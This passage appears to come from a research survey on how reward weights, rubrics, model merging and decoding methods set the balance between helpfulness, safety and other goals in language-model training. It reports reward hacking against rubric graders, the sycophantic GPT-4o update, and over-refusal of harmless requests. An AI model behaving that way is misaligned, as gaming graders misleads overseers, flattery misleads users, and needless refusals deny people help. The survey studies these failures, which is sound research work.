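The top row suggests why style behaved so differently. Imitation alone had brought correct style to 56.2%, but reinforcement learning on the helpfulness score then eliminated it. With the original hand-set weights, an ideal refusal earns only two thirds of a point more than one in imperfect style, which was evidently too little to outweigh the helpfulness score. At ten times the weights, the difference is 6.7 points. Correct style must appear somewhere between these two settings, but two runs aren't enough to determine where, or how suddenly.

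The fitted weights did better on style and on answering safe requests, but they didn't produce the safest model. Removing the helpfulness score from safety prompts, which is like making the rule weights infinitely large, changed each result by less than 2.5 points. The rules already determined most of the outcome at the fitted weights, so the exact weighting of rules against helpfulness made little difference.

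### Weights that nobody wrote down

The rule weights only affect how answers to the same request score against each other. A model over-refuses when it mistakes one kind of request for another, and how training corrects that mistake depends on how often each kind appears in the training prompts. By default, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used equal numbers of prompts that called for hard refusals and prompts that called for compliance. When they varied this ratio without changing the reward, they saw a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

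The mix of prompts also affected style. Soft refusals were poor at first, when there were about a quarter as many prompts for them as for compliance. Adding soft-refusal prompts until the numbers matched improved the refusals without harming the other safety results.

The first model trained on the human-labelled data refused every safe request in the test set, and so achieved a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the annotators' instructions, which asked for diverse answers to each prompt but didn't ask for refusals among the bad answers to safe requests, and only a third of those requests had one. As a result, the reward model was trained on three times as many refusals ranked high as ranked low. It scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though the safety data made up just 1% of its training data.

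To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the poorer answers to each safe request with a refusal. The model that scored 84.7% in the human evaluation learned from this corrected data. Some imbalance may have remained, in which case a better-designed set of human labels would have narrowed the gap with the rule-based model.

Training mostly on harmful tasks doesn't always lead to visible over-refusal. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents on 2,000 harmful tasks, 235 sensitive ones and only 118 harmless ones. The average risk score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary function calls fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. Their reward scores tool choice, the inputs given to tools, the final response and helpfulness, with weights from 0 to 3 that depend on the type of task. Separate weights for harmless tasks may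 have protected usefulness. The function-calling test might also miss refusals of harmless tasks that sound dangerous.

DeepMind had faced the same issue with Sparrow, an early chatbot trained on written rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats and financial advice. They asked people to talk the model into breaking one rule at a time, then trained a reward model on the resulting judgements to estimate whether an answer follows each rule. Sparrow's reward was the mean of the rule scores plus a general preference score. The two had different ranges, so the researchers first normalised each with a running mean and standard deviation.

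All 23 rules had the same weight, so making a threat counted no more than giving financial advice. Averaging also makes any single rule easy to outweigh. If an answer scores 0.01 on one rule and 1 on all the others, its mean falls by only 4%. When Sparrow had to pick the best of several finished answers, Glaese and colleagues used a geometric mean instead, which falls by 18% in this case.

People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. It did worst on rules with little training data, including those on stereotypes and medical advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules partly to protect the people doing the probing from distress. Adding hostile conversations to the training prompts reduced violations, as did the rule reward, and combining the two worked best. The amount of data per rule and the choice of prompts thus affected how well Sparrow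 followed each rule, although neither appears in the reward formula.

### A rubric for every prompt

OpenAI applies the same rules to every request of a given type. Since 2025, many researchers have instead used rubrics, which are checklists written for a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write criteria for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For example, the rubric for a question about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic marks a safe dose as essential and an interpretation of one lab value as optional.

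A judge model checks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The rubric writer labels each criterion, and Gunjal and colleagues assigned each label a weight by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret, but hard to tune and sometimes brittle.

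The importance labels made little difference. Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. Training with the full rubrics gave 37.2%, and training without the labels gave 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights.

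Part of the reason may be that Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO, which gives more influence to criteria that vary more. Suppose 98% of responses meet an essential criterion with a weight of 1.0, and half meet an optional one with a weight of 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the criterion's standard deviation gives 0.14 for the essential criterion and 0.15 for the optional one, so the optional criterion has slightly more influence on training even though its weight is less than a third as large.

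Other tests of rubric weights have mixed results. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines how well different weights rank answers, without training a model on them. It compares equal weights with a benchmark's official importance weights in ten settings. The official weights lowered accuracy in four and made no difference in two. Weights fitted with a hinge loss, following Mu and colleagues, did better, but they require labelled data and overfit easily. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. It starts with weights assigned by a teacher model, which can overemphasise secondary behaviours, and refits them to reproduce known rankings.

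There is also good evidence that well-chosen weights can help. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model compares criteria two at a time to decide which matters more, and a procedure checks these comparisons for contradictions before turning them into weights. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with these weights improved its win rate on a test of general instruction following by 40.9%, compared with 14.1% for equal weights. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Gunjal and colleagues, because the criteria and tasks differ, and direct comparisons may capture importance better than four labels with hand-picked values.

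A small change in weights may have no noticeable effect. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) rewards a model for agreeing with both a supplied rubric and one it writes itself. Moving the ratio between these rewards from 5:3 to 3:5 changed results by at most 1.3%. That is reassuring for a developer who is unsure whether to use 0.4 or 0.6, but it is little evidence about the effect of a tenfold change like the one OpenAI tried.

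Some researchers let rubric weights change during training. *Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight towards the criteria on which the model can still improve most. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises both the wording and the weights of criteria, and freezing both lowered the score on a hard version of HealthBench by 3.2 points. *MatrixReward* (2026) points out that the criteria most useful for learning at a given stage need not be the ones people consider most important, so safety can lose weight once the model usually satisfies it.

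### Gaming the grader

A weight multiplies the grader's score, including any error in it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and describes reward hacking as training that increases the bias. Raising the weight on a criterion therefore also raises the reward for responses that the grader scores too highly on it.

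Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a model gets credit for criteria it hasn't met. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak or a strong grader, and had three frontier models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of the new credits at the start of training and 65% at the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

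The graders' mistakes were often simple. The graders gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but less often.

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in evaluating their main results. A difference of 1.6 points between two ways of weighting a rubric could therefore easily reflect how well each model learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

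A better grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the frontier models the rubrics, the frontier models chose the response of the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, they chose the untrained model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by about 1 point but lowered conciseness by 2.9 and factual correctness by 0.9.

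The rubric weights are a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, and less than 9% was on criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and that they didn't try different weights.

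Some of the "contains" criteria concern safety, such as whether the response advises the user to see a doctor. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), these safety criteria had 8.4% of the weight in this experiment, and a model can satisfy them by appending a standard disclaimer. A developer who tripled their weight to make the model safer might mainly get more disclaimers.

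*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more direct test of the weighted sum, also on medical advice. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubrics raised its score for covering the criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score for appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria that training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

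Before training, the researchers edited the original model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changes it. They report that neither changing the weights nor shortening the responses by 42% stopped the fall in appropriateness.

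Changing how the criteria combine helped. The paper's method sorts them into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the response meets every criterion in it. Suppose one group contains an urgent decision that the model gets right 20% of the time and four easy tips that it includes 90% of the time each, all independently. In an equally weighted sum, a small improvement on the decision raises the expected reward as much as the same improvement on one tip. With grouping, it raises the reward 4.5 times as much, because the tips earn nothing unless the decision is also right.

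Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if, for example, the response delays urgent care. This addresses a weakness also described in *RubricArmor* (2026), that a response loses no reward for violating a requirement the rubric omits. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also make rubrics harder to exploit, by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. They found that dropping 30% to 50% of them worked best.

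Grouping with failure clauses raised coverage from 32.1 to 35.0 and appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' points are still added together, so a response that fails the group containing the urgent decision can earn most of its reward from the other groups.

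## Can the balance be set after training, by mixing models?

Rule weights and most of the other numbers discussed so far take effect during training, so a developer who dislikes the resulting balance has to train again. With a rewarded soup, which is an average of models each trained on one reward, the developer can choose the balance after training.

### One model per reward

Rame and colleagues start every training run from the same model. With two rewards, one run produces parameters θ₁ and the other produces θ₂. The soup is

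θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

Here λ is the mixing coefficient, although elsewhere it stands for a Lagrange multiplier. The soup is a single model of the usual size, so running it takes no more compute than running either of the two models it combines. The developer can try several values of λ without further training, score each mixture on held-out prompts and keep the best one.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses, which they test by experiment. The first is linear mode connectivity. For every reward R and every λ from 0 to 1,

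R((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)R(θ₁) + λR(θ₂)

If the two models score 2 and 6 for helpfulness, for example, an equal mix should score at least 4. Under the second hypothesis, Pareto optimality, the mixtures together cover the whole Pareto front of the training procedure.

The first hypothesis can hold even when the second fails. Suppose one model scores 6 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and the other scores 2 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness. An equal mix that scores 4.5 on both satisfies the first hypothesis. But if a model trained directly on the equally weighted sum would score 5.5 on both, the mix is not on the front.

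Both hypotheses rely on the models starting from the same good pre-trained model, which keeps their parameters from drifting far apart. Linear mode connectivity doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and the curvatures of the rewards line up. They consider this a reasonable simplification when the parameters stay close, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the hypotheses hold for real networks.

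### How close soups come to the front

The main language experiments started from LLaMA-7B, already fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction examples. For summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. Rame and colleagues compared soups of two models with models each trained on a different weighted sum of the same rewards. They measured hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike in *Dynamic Reward Weighting*.

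| Texts to summarise | Soups | Separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soups did about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit posts, though the Reddit difference is too small to mean much. This is a good result for a method that needs only two training runs.

There is less evidence for other language tasks. For answers to technical questions, film reviews and conversation, the experiments compared the soups with a single model trained on the average of the two rewards, and the soups' front passed through that model's result. The reward models for these tasks all scored whether a response was adequate, and differed mainly in how they were built. None of the LLaMA experiments tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which are likely to conflict more.

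Results in other fields varied a little. For a simulated walking robot, training on equal weights slightly beat the soups. For image generation, the soups beat weighted training, and giving a second model 10% or 20% of the mix raised the first model's score on the reward it was trained on. A developer who changes the mix may therefore improve the model as well as shift its balance.

### Reaching the front and landing on the requested point

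A soup can cover the entire front and still miss the trade-off that a developer asked for. In some cases, though, the mixing coefficient does match the requested weight. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the first reward is −θ² and the second is −(θ − 1)². Training on each reward alone gives θ = 0 and θ = 1, so a soup with coefficient λ has θ = λ. If the developer gives the second reward a weight of μ and the first a weight of 1 − μ, the best model has θ = μ. Setting λ = μ therefore gives the best model for every choice of weights. For example, equal weights and an equal mix both give θ = 0.5.

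Now let the second reward be −4(θ − 1)². It is still highest at θ = 1, so the two trained models and all their mixtures stay the same. The weighted sum is now highest at

θ = 4μ / (1 + 3μ)

When the two rewards are weighted equally, the best θ is 0.8, but the equal mix still gives 0.5, which is best only for a developer who gives the second reward a weight of 0.2. Both working hypotheses hold exactly in this example, since every θ from 0 to 1 is on the front and some mixture reaches it. But they cover only which trade-offs the soup can reach, not which λ a developer should choose for a given preference.

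Rame and colleagues tested this choice in an image-captioning experiment. One reward measured how many of a generated caption's words appeared in captions written by people, and the other put more emphasis on how many of the words in those human captions the generated caption included. Setting λ equal to the stated preference came close to the best result available from the soup, as did choosing λ on separate data. This was an easy test, though, because the two rewards are closely related and use the same scale from 0 to 1.

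The closed-form solution helps explain when the two numbers should match. With β at 1, the ideal model trained only on helpfulness has log-odds of 4 in favour of reply A, which complies with the risky request in the earlier example, and the ideal model trained only on safety has log-odds of −4. Averaging these with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.8, or odds of about 2.2 to 1, the same as training one model on the weighted sum. If the safety scores doubled, the safety model's log-odds would be −8, and the average would still match the weighted sum.

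A soup averages parameters instead of log-odds, but Rame and colleagues show that the result is similar to averaging predictions when the parameters stay close. The mixing coefficient should therefore match the stated preference best when the mixed models share a β, train to completion and stay near their starting point. The one-parameter example has no penalty for moving away from the starting point, so each model reaches its own optimum, and the extra strength of the second reward has no effect on the trained model.

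The effect of a given mixing coefficient also depends on how long each model was trained. If the second model's training had stopped early, at θ = 0.6, the equal mix would have been at θ = 0.3. This makes published mixing coefficients hard to compare, even when the rewards are the same.

### Bone Soups and tests at the requested weight

A later method, Bone Soups, trains each model on a mixture of rewards and adjusts the mixing coefficients to account for it. For example, one model might be trained with 70% weight on the first reward and 30% on the second, and another with the reverse. If the adjustment is linear, getting a 60% weight on the first reward requires mixing 75% of the first model with 25% of the second, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. The behaviours of these models conflict less than those of models trained on a single reward, and are closer to the compromises that the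 merged model has to produce.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) compared both kinds of soup with their own method, MAESTRO, which trains one model that takes the weights from its prompt, and with two earlier single-model methods, RiC and Panacea. All the methods started from LLaMA-2-7B. On prompts from BeaverTails, the researchers requested eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0, and used the same weights to calculate each method's score.

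| Method | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | Training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Training a separate model for each of the eleven weightings took 102 GPU-hours in total, so soups save a lot of training. Their scores leave room for improvement. The scores don't show how much of the shortfall comes from using the wrong coefficient for a given weighting, because worse trade-offs at every coefficient would lower the same averages. Separating the two causes would require comparing the soup at the requested coefficient with the same soup at its best coefficient, as in the captioning test.

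In Lee and colleagues' tests, Bone Soups improved on rewarded soups, but its results depended heavily on the skew. Its front collapsed at some values, including a 60% share for the main reward, which they say the original paper recommends. They also left out a step that extrapolates beyond the trained models, because the released code tunes it on data that overlaps with the training set. Lee and colleagues developed a competing method, and their results may understate what the full version of Bone Soups can do.

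Released models use averaging too, often for a different purpose. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes averaging models from runs with different data or training settings at each stage of post-training. Those runs all have the same overall goal, so averaging them is a way to improve quality and doesn't set a trade-off. The method in Cohere's report on Command A (2025) is closer to a rewarded soup. Cohere merged specialist models, including one for safety, and gave each a weight. Changing the safety model's weight could well shift the balance, even if Cohere chose that weight for another reason.

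### Adding and subtracting behaviour

A soup's coefficients add up to one, so more of one model means less of the other. Writing θ₀ for the starting model, the soup is the same as

θ₀ + (1 − λ)(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ(θ₂ − θ₀)

Each bracket is the change that training on one reward produced. Preference vectors, from Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, let the developer scale such changes independently. The researchers use DPO to train one model on helpfulness comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the labels swapped, which teaches it to be unhelpful. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a helpfulness vector φ_h. A harmlessness vector φ_s comes from two more models. The final model is

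θ = θ₀ + η_h φ_h + η_s φ_s

where the developer chooses the coefficients η_h and η_s. Liang and colleagues measured the response to this dial on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with each coefficient at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, changed smoothly in the intended directions, and negative coefficients reversed the effects. In a separate sweep, the scores peaked at coefficients of about 1, so higher settings shouldn't be expected to keep improving the model. The researchers used 1 as their default and describe the best way to choose the coefficients as an open problem.

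A coefficient of 1 can have very different effects depending on how the preference vectors were made. With both coefficients at 1, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 10.1% of a set of harmless factual questions when Liang and colleagues made the vectors with DPO, and 69.8% when they used PPO. A rewarded soup, also trained with PPO, refused 18.9%. The DPO vectors therefore led to fewer refusals than the soup, but the training algorithm may explain most of that difference.

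The vectors also varied more between training runs with PPO than with DPO. Across three runs with different random seeds, the helpfulness vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with PPO and 0.999 with DPO, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A developer who retrains with PPO and keeps the old coefficient is therefore applying it to a largely different vector.

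Adding a vector for one objective can also change the scores on others. Liang and colleagues added a vector for psychologically supportive answers to a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model that already had helpfulness and harmlessness vectors. Support improved a great deal, but the honesty score fell from −1.17 to −1.86, below the starting model's −1.58. Harmlessness also fell, from 3.59 to 2.91, although its coefficient stayed at 1. Adding an honesty vector raised honesty to −0.07 and lowered harmlessness a little further.

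### Stating the weights in the prompt

MAESTRO sets the balance through the prompt instead of mixing models. Each prompt opens with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the training reward is the sum of the two rewards, weighted by those same percentages. After training, a user changes the balance by changing the percentages.

Without this training, models respond weakly to such instructions. When Lee and colleagues gave the same instructions to the starting model, its scores barely moved. A model trained on one pair of goals covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's on a second pair it had not trained on, so it had evidently learned something general about following stated weights.

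The developer still has to decide which weights to use in training. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed distributions of weights. The one concentrated around equal weights worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. MAESTRO instead keeps shifting training towards the weights at which the current model scores worst. This resembles the algorithms that move the weights during training, but MAESTRO changes only how often each setting appears, and the reward still uses the user's stated weights.

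In one published example, the model's answers changed sensibly with the weights. Asked what someone could "hunt for fun", it listed deer, ducks and other game at 100% helpfulness, added advice about local laws and licences at equal weights, and refused to answer at 100% harmlessness.

The same problem appeared on a larger scale with prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons for helpful and harmless assistants. At settings that favoured harmlessness, models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness reward model penalised them. When Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training, they found that in the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front, shifting the setting further towards harmlessness lowered the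 scores for both harmlessness and helpfulness.

They consider BeaverTails a cleaner test, because its prompts are harmful and refusal is the right response. The hunting question comes from BeaverTails, though, so refusal isn't right for every prompt. MAESTRO did stay ahead of the other methods on BeaverTails under the new reward models. RiC fell far behind on both datasets. It learns by imitation to produce responses that match target scores stated in the prompt, which probably ties it closely to the models that supplied those scores.

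A percentage in the prompt also has the units problem. MAESTRO trains on the reward models' raw scores, so doubling the harmlessness scores would change what "80% harmless" means. The KL penalty is stronger, relative to the rewards, for behaviour that the model shares across all settings. If training gives two goals equal weight on average, that behaviour receives only half of each reward but the full penalty, so β is in effect twice as high as in a model trained on one reward alone. Lee and colleagues obtained better fronts by dividing β by the number of goals, although those runs also allowed the model to move further from its reference, which may account for part of the gain.

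Sometimes the goals conflict so little that changing the weights has little effect, whatever the method. For one pair of summary reward models, the two scores ranked responses almost independently, and MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every setting. Models trained separately for each weighting also differed only slightly. If changing a weight has no effect, a developer should check whether the goals conflict before blaming the method.

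### Weighting the next word

Another method, multi-objective decoding, sets the balance during generation. It runs several models, each trained for one goal, and combines their next-token probabilities using the requested weights. This applies the log-odds averaging described above one token at a time. The result only approximates the ideal policy, because the exact formula applies to complete responses. The method also has to run every model at every step.

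*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. It runs one model with several prompts, each stating a different goal, such as concise language. The next token's probability is roughly the product of its probabilities under these prompts, each raised to the power of that goal's weight. MATO also includes a prompt that states all the goals, and refines the result with up to 80 small optimisation steps per token.

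The user's weights don't stay fixed while the response is being written. For each goal, MATO tracks a running total S of how much that goal's prompt raises the log-probability of the text so far. A high total suggests that the response already serves the goal well. The weight on goal k becomes

wₖ = uₖe^(−Sₖ/τ) / (u₁e^(−S₁/τ) + … + u_Ke^(−S_K/τ))

where u is the weight that the user stated and τ controls how far the weights can move. Suppose a user asks for 0.8 on expertise and 0.2 on accessibility, and the running totals reach 3 and 1. With τ at 1, the setting in the experiments, the weights become 0.35 and 0.65. The goal that the user ranked first now has the lower weight. This stops the response from neglecting accessibility, but it also weakens the user's control over the balance.

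Luo and colleagues measured how results changed as the stated weights for helpfulness and humour varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. MATO produced a better front than putting the weights in an ordinary prompt, which gave poorly spread results. Methods that required training also produced smooth, well-spread fronts, but generally with lower scores. Luo and colleagues plotted the fronts but gave no number for how closely each result matched the requested weights, and they didn't test harmlessness. They also chose τ using prompts on which every goal had equal weight, so the choice didn't consider how well the method preserves an unequal preference.

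### A safety limit at generation time

LARA, Chittepu and colleagues' method for applying a safety limit during generation, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how responses are selected. In its best-of-N version, the model writes N responses and a scorer picks the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the helpfulness score, c is the cost and λ is now the multiplier. LARA uses sample responses to a small set of prompts to estimate the λ needed to meet the developer's limit.

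Chittepu and colleagues calculate λ from the closed-form solution, which best-of-N only approximates. For replies A and B, with β at 1 and a limit of −1, the correct λ is 1.27 and the ideal policy picks A 25% of the time. At that λ, best-of-N with N = 4 picks A only if all four samples are A, which happens 6% of the time. At any λ below 1, it picks A 94% of the time. With N = 4, it can pick A 25% of the time only if λ is exactly 1 and the resulting tie between A and B is broken in a particular way.

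Real prompts produce more varied responses, and averaging over many prompts smooths out such jumps. On the BeaverTails test set, Chittepu and colleagues measured average helpfulness and cost at a range of values of λ for two models with about 3 billion parameters each. Cost exceeded the limit when λ was below the calibrated value and met the limit when λ was above it. Raising λ further reduced helpfulness and wasn't needed to meet the limit. The experiment directly tested whether λ controls the balance, and it succeeded as judged by the reward and cost models' scores.

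They also tried λ in methods that score each token as the model writes, for which the calibration is only a heuristic. The strongest of these, CD-Q, trains a model to predict the eventual reward of an unfinished response. CD-Q's harmlessness rose steadily with λ, but all the token-level methods scored below the starting model on helpfulness. Safe RLHF, which changes the model's parameters, still gave the best overall balance.

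The best-of-N result looks much weaker when GPT-4o-mini rates the responses. For the Llama model, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed between λ = 0, the calibrated 0.6 and a much stricter 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that both ratings reflect a general impression of the response, since they had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This is plausible, but the ratings would be equally flat if a higher λ selected responses that the cost model scores better for reasons a reader wouldn't notice. Telling the two explanations apart would require ratings by people.

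## Does the intended balance appear when the model is in use?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and then discovered that the new version was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. The document also describes how the training rewards had changed, which makes this one of the few public cases where a developer connects a problem in use to the balance between rewards.

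### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. It says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

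A signal can lose influence in this way even if nobody changes its weight. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model can either criticise it or praise it. The primary signal scores criticism 1 point higher, and the new signal scores praise 3 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the new one 0.2, criticism leads by 0.4 points. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two replies equal probability, the ideal policy criticises the plan about 55 times as often as it praises it. Raising the new signal's weight to 0.4 while keeping the primary signal's at 1 puts praise ahead by 0.2 points, and the policy then praises the plan about seven times as often as it criticises it.

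OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they weren't specifically looking for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

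The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because their measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, the ratings will favour a sycophantic model both in training and in the test. Using real users as judges doesn't remove the problem of testing a model on its own training reward.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and saw by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. These changes affect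 how OpenAI evaluates and approves models, but it announced no new weighting of the rewards.

The account shows that a large developer approved a model on favourable test results and then found the wrong balance in use, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and reports no training run without the thumbs signal. It doesn't publish the weights, say what the primary signal was or give figures for sycophancy before and after the update. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

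It is also unclear how new the thumbs data was. Three days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) had described such ratings as part of how OpenAI teaches its models and attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both accounts could be right if earlier models used the ratings differently. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought the reward was the first of its kind and that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. If he is right, a smaller weight might have reduced the problem without removing it.

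### Reading priorities from finished models

Outsiders can measure a model's balance without knowing its trade-off weights by giving it requests that put two values in conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), the largest such study in this report, tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models wrote requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Zhang and colleagues also made versions in which the user leans towards one of the values, and kept about 300,000 varied requests for analysis.

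For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then scored every model's response on it. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values gives the larger figure. If half the models score 2 and the other half score 5, disagreement is 1.5, which was the threshold for a high-disagreement case. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

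Some of the differences were between companies. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. Other values, such as business effectiveness, did not divide clearly by company, although some models expressed them 4.5 times as often as others.

The five OpenAI models are the most useful comparison because OpenAI trains them all to follow the same published policy, its Model Spec. After Zhang and colleagues removed similar requests, there were still more than 26,000 on which these models disagreed strongly. Three language models judged whether the responses followed the policy. By majority vote, all five OpenAI models passed on 76.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on only 17.9% of those where they disagreed strongly. All five failed on 1.1% of the random requests and 5.1% of the strong-disagreement requests. Zhang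 and colleagues traced many of these shared failures to contradictions or ambiguities in the policy.

The policy also allowed compliant responses to strike different balances. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges considered every response compliant. So a developer who trained several models to follow a written policy would still need to measure how helpful each one is when it refuses.

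These measurements depend on the judges, who agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses as problematic, compared with 35.5% for o3. The requests were also designed to create conflict, so the figures don't measure how often users encounter these problems.

The choice of value pairs also matters, since two values drawn at random may hardly conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) instead takes 12 pairs from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which treats certain values, such as power and universalism, as opposites.

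A more basic limit is that none of this evidence includes the trade-off weights used in training. If Claude favours ethical responsibility more than GPT-4.1 does, Anthropic may have given that value more weight, but the cause could equally be the training data or the wording of a policy. Zhang and colleagues measured the realised balance, but nobody can use their results to test how well the nominal weights worked without knowing what those weights were.

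### Inferring weights from choices

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, came closer to the training process by measuring models repeatedly while they trained. They used a task from research on politeness. Someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the model chooses among eight phrases, such as "not amazing". An existing theory of how people make this choice gives each phrase u the probability

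P(u) ∝ exp(α · [ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)])

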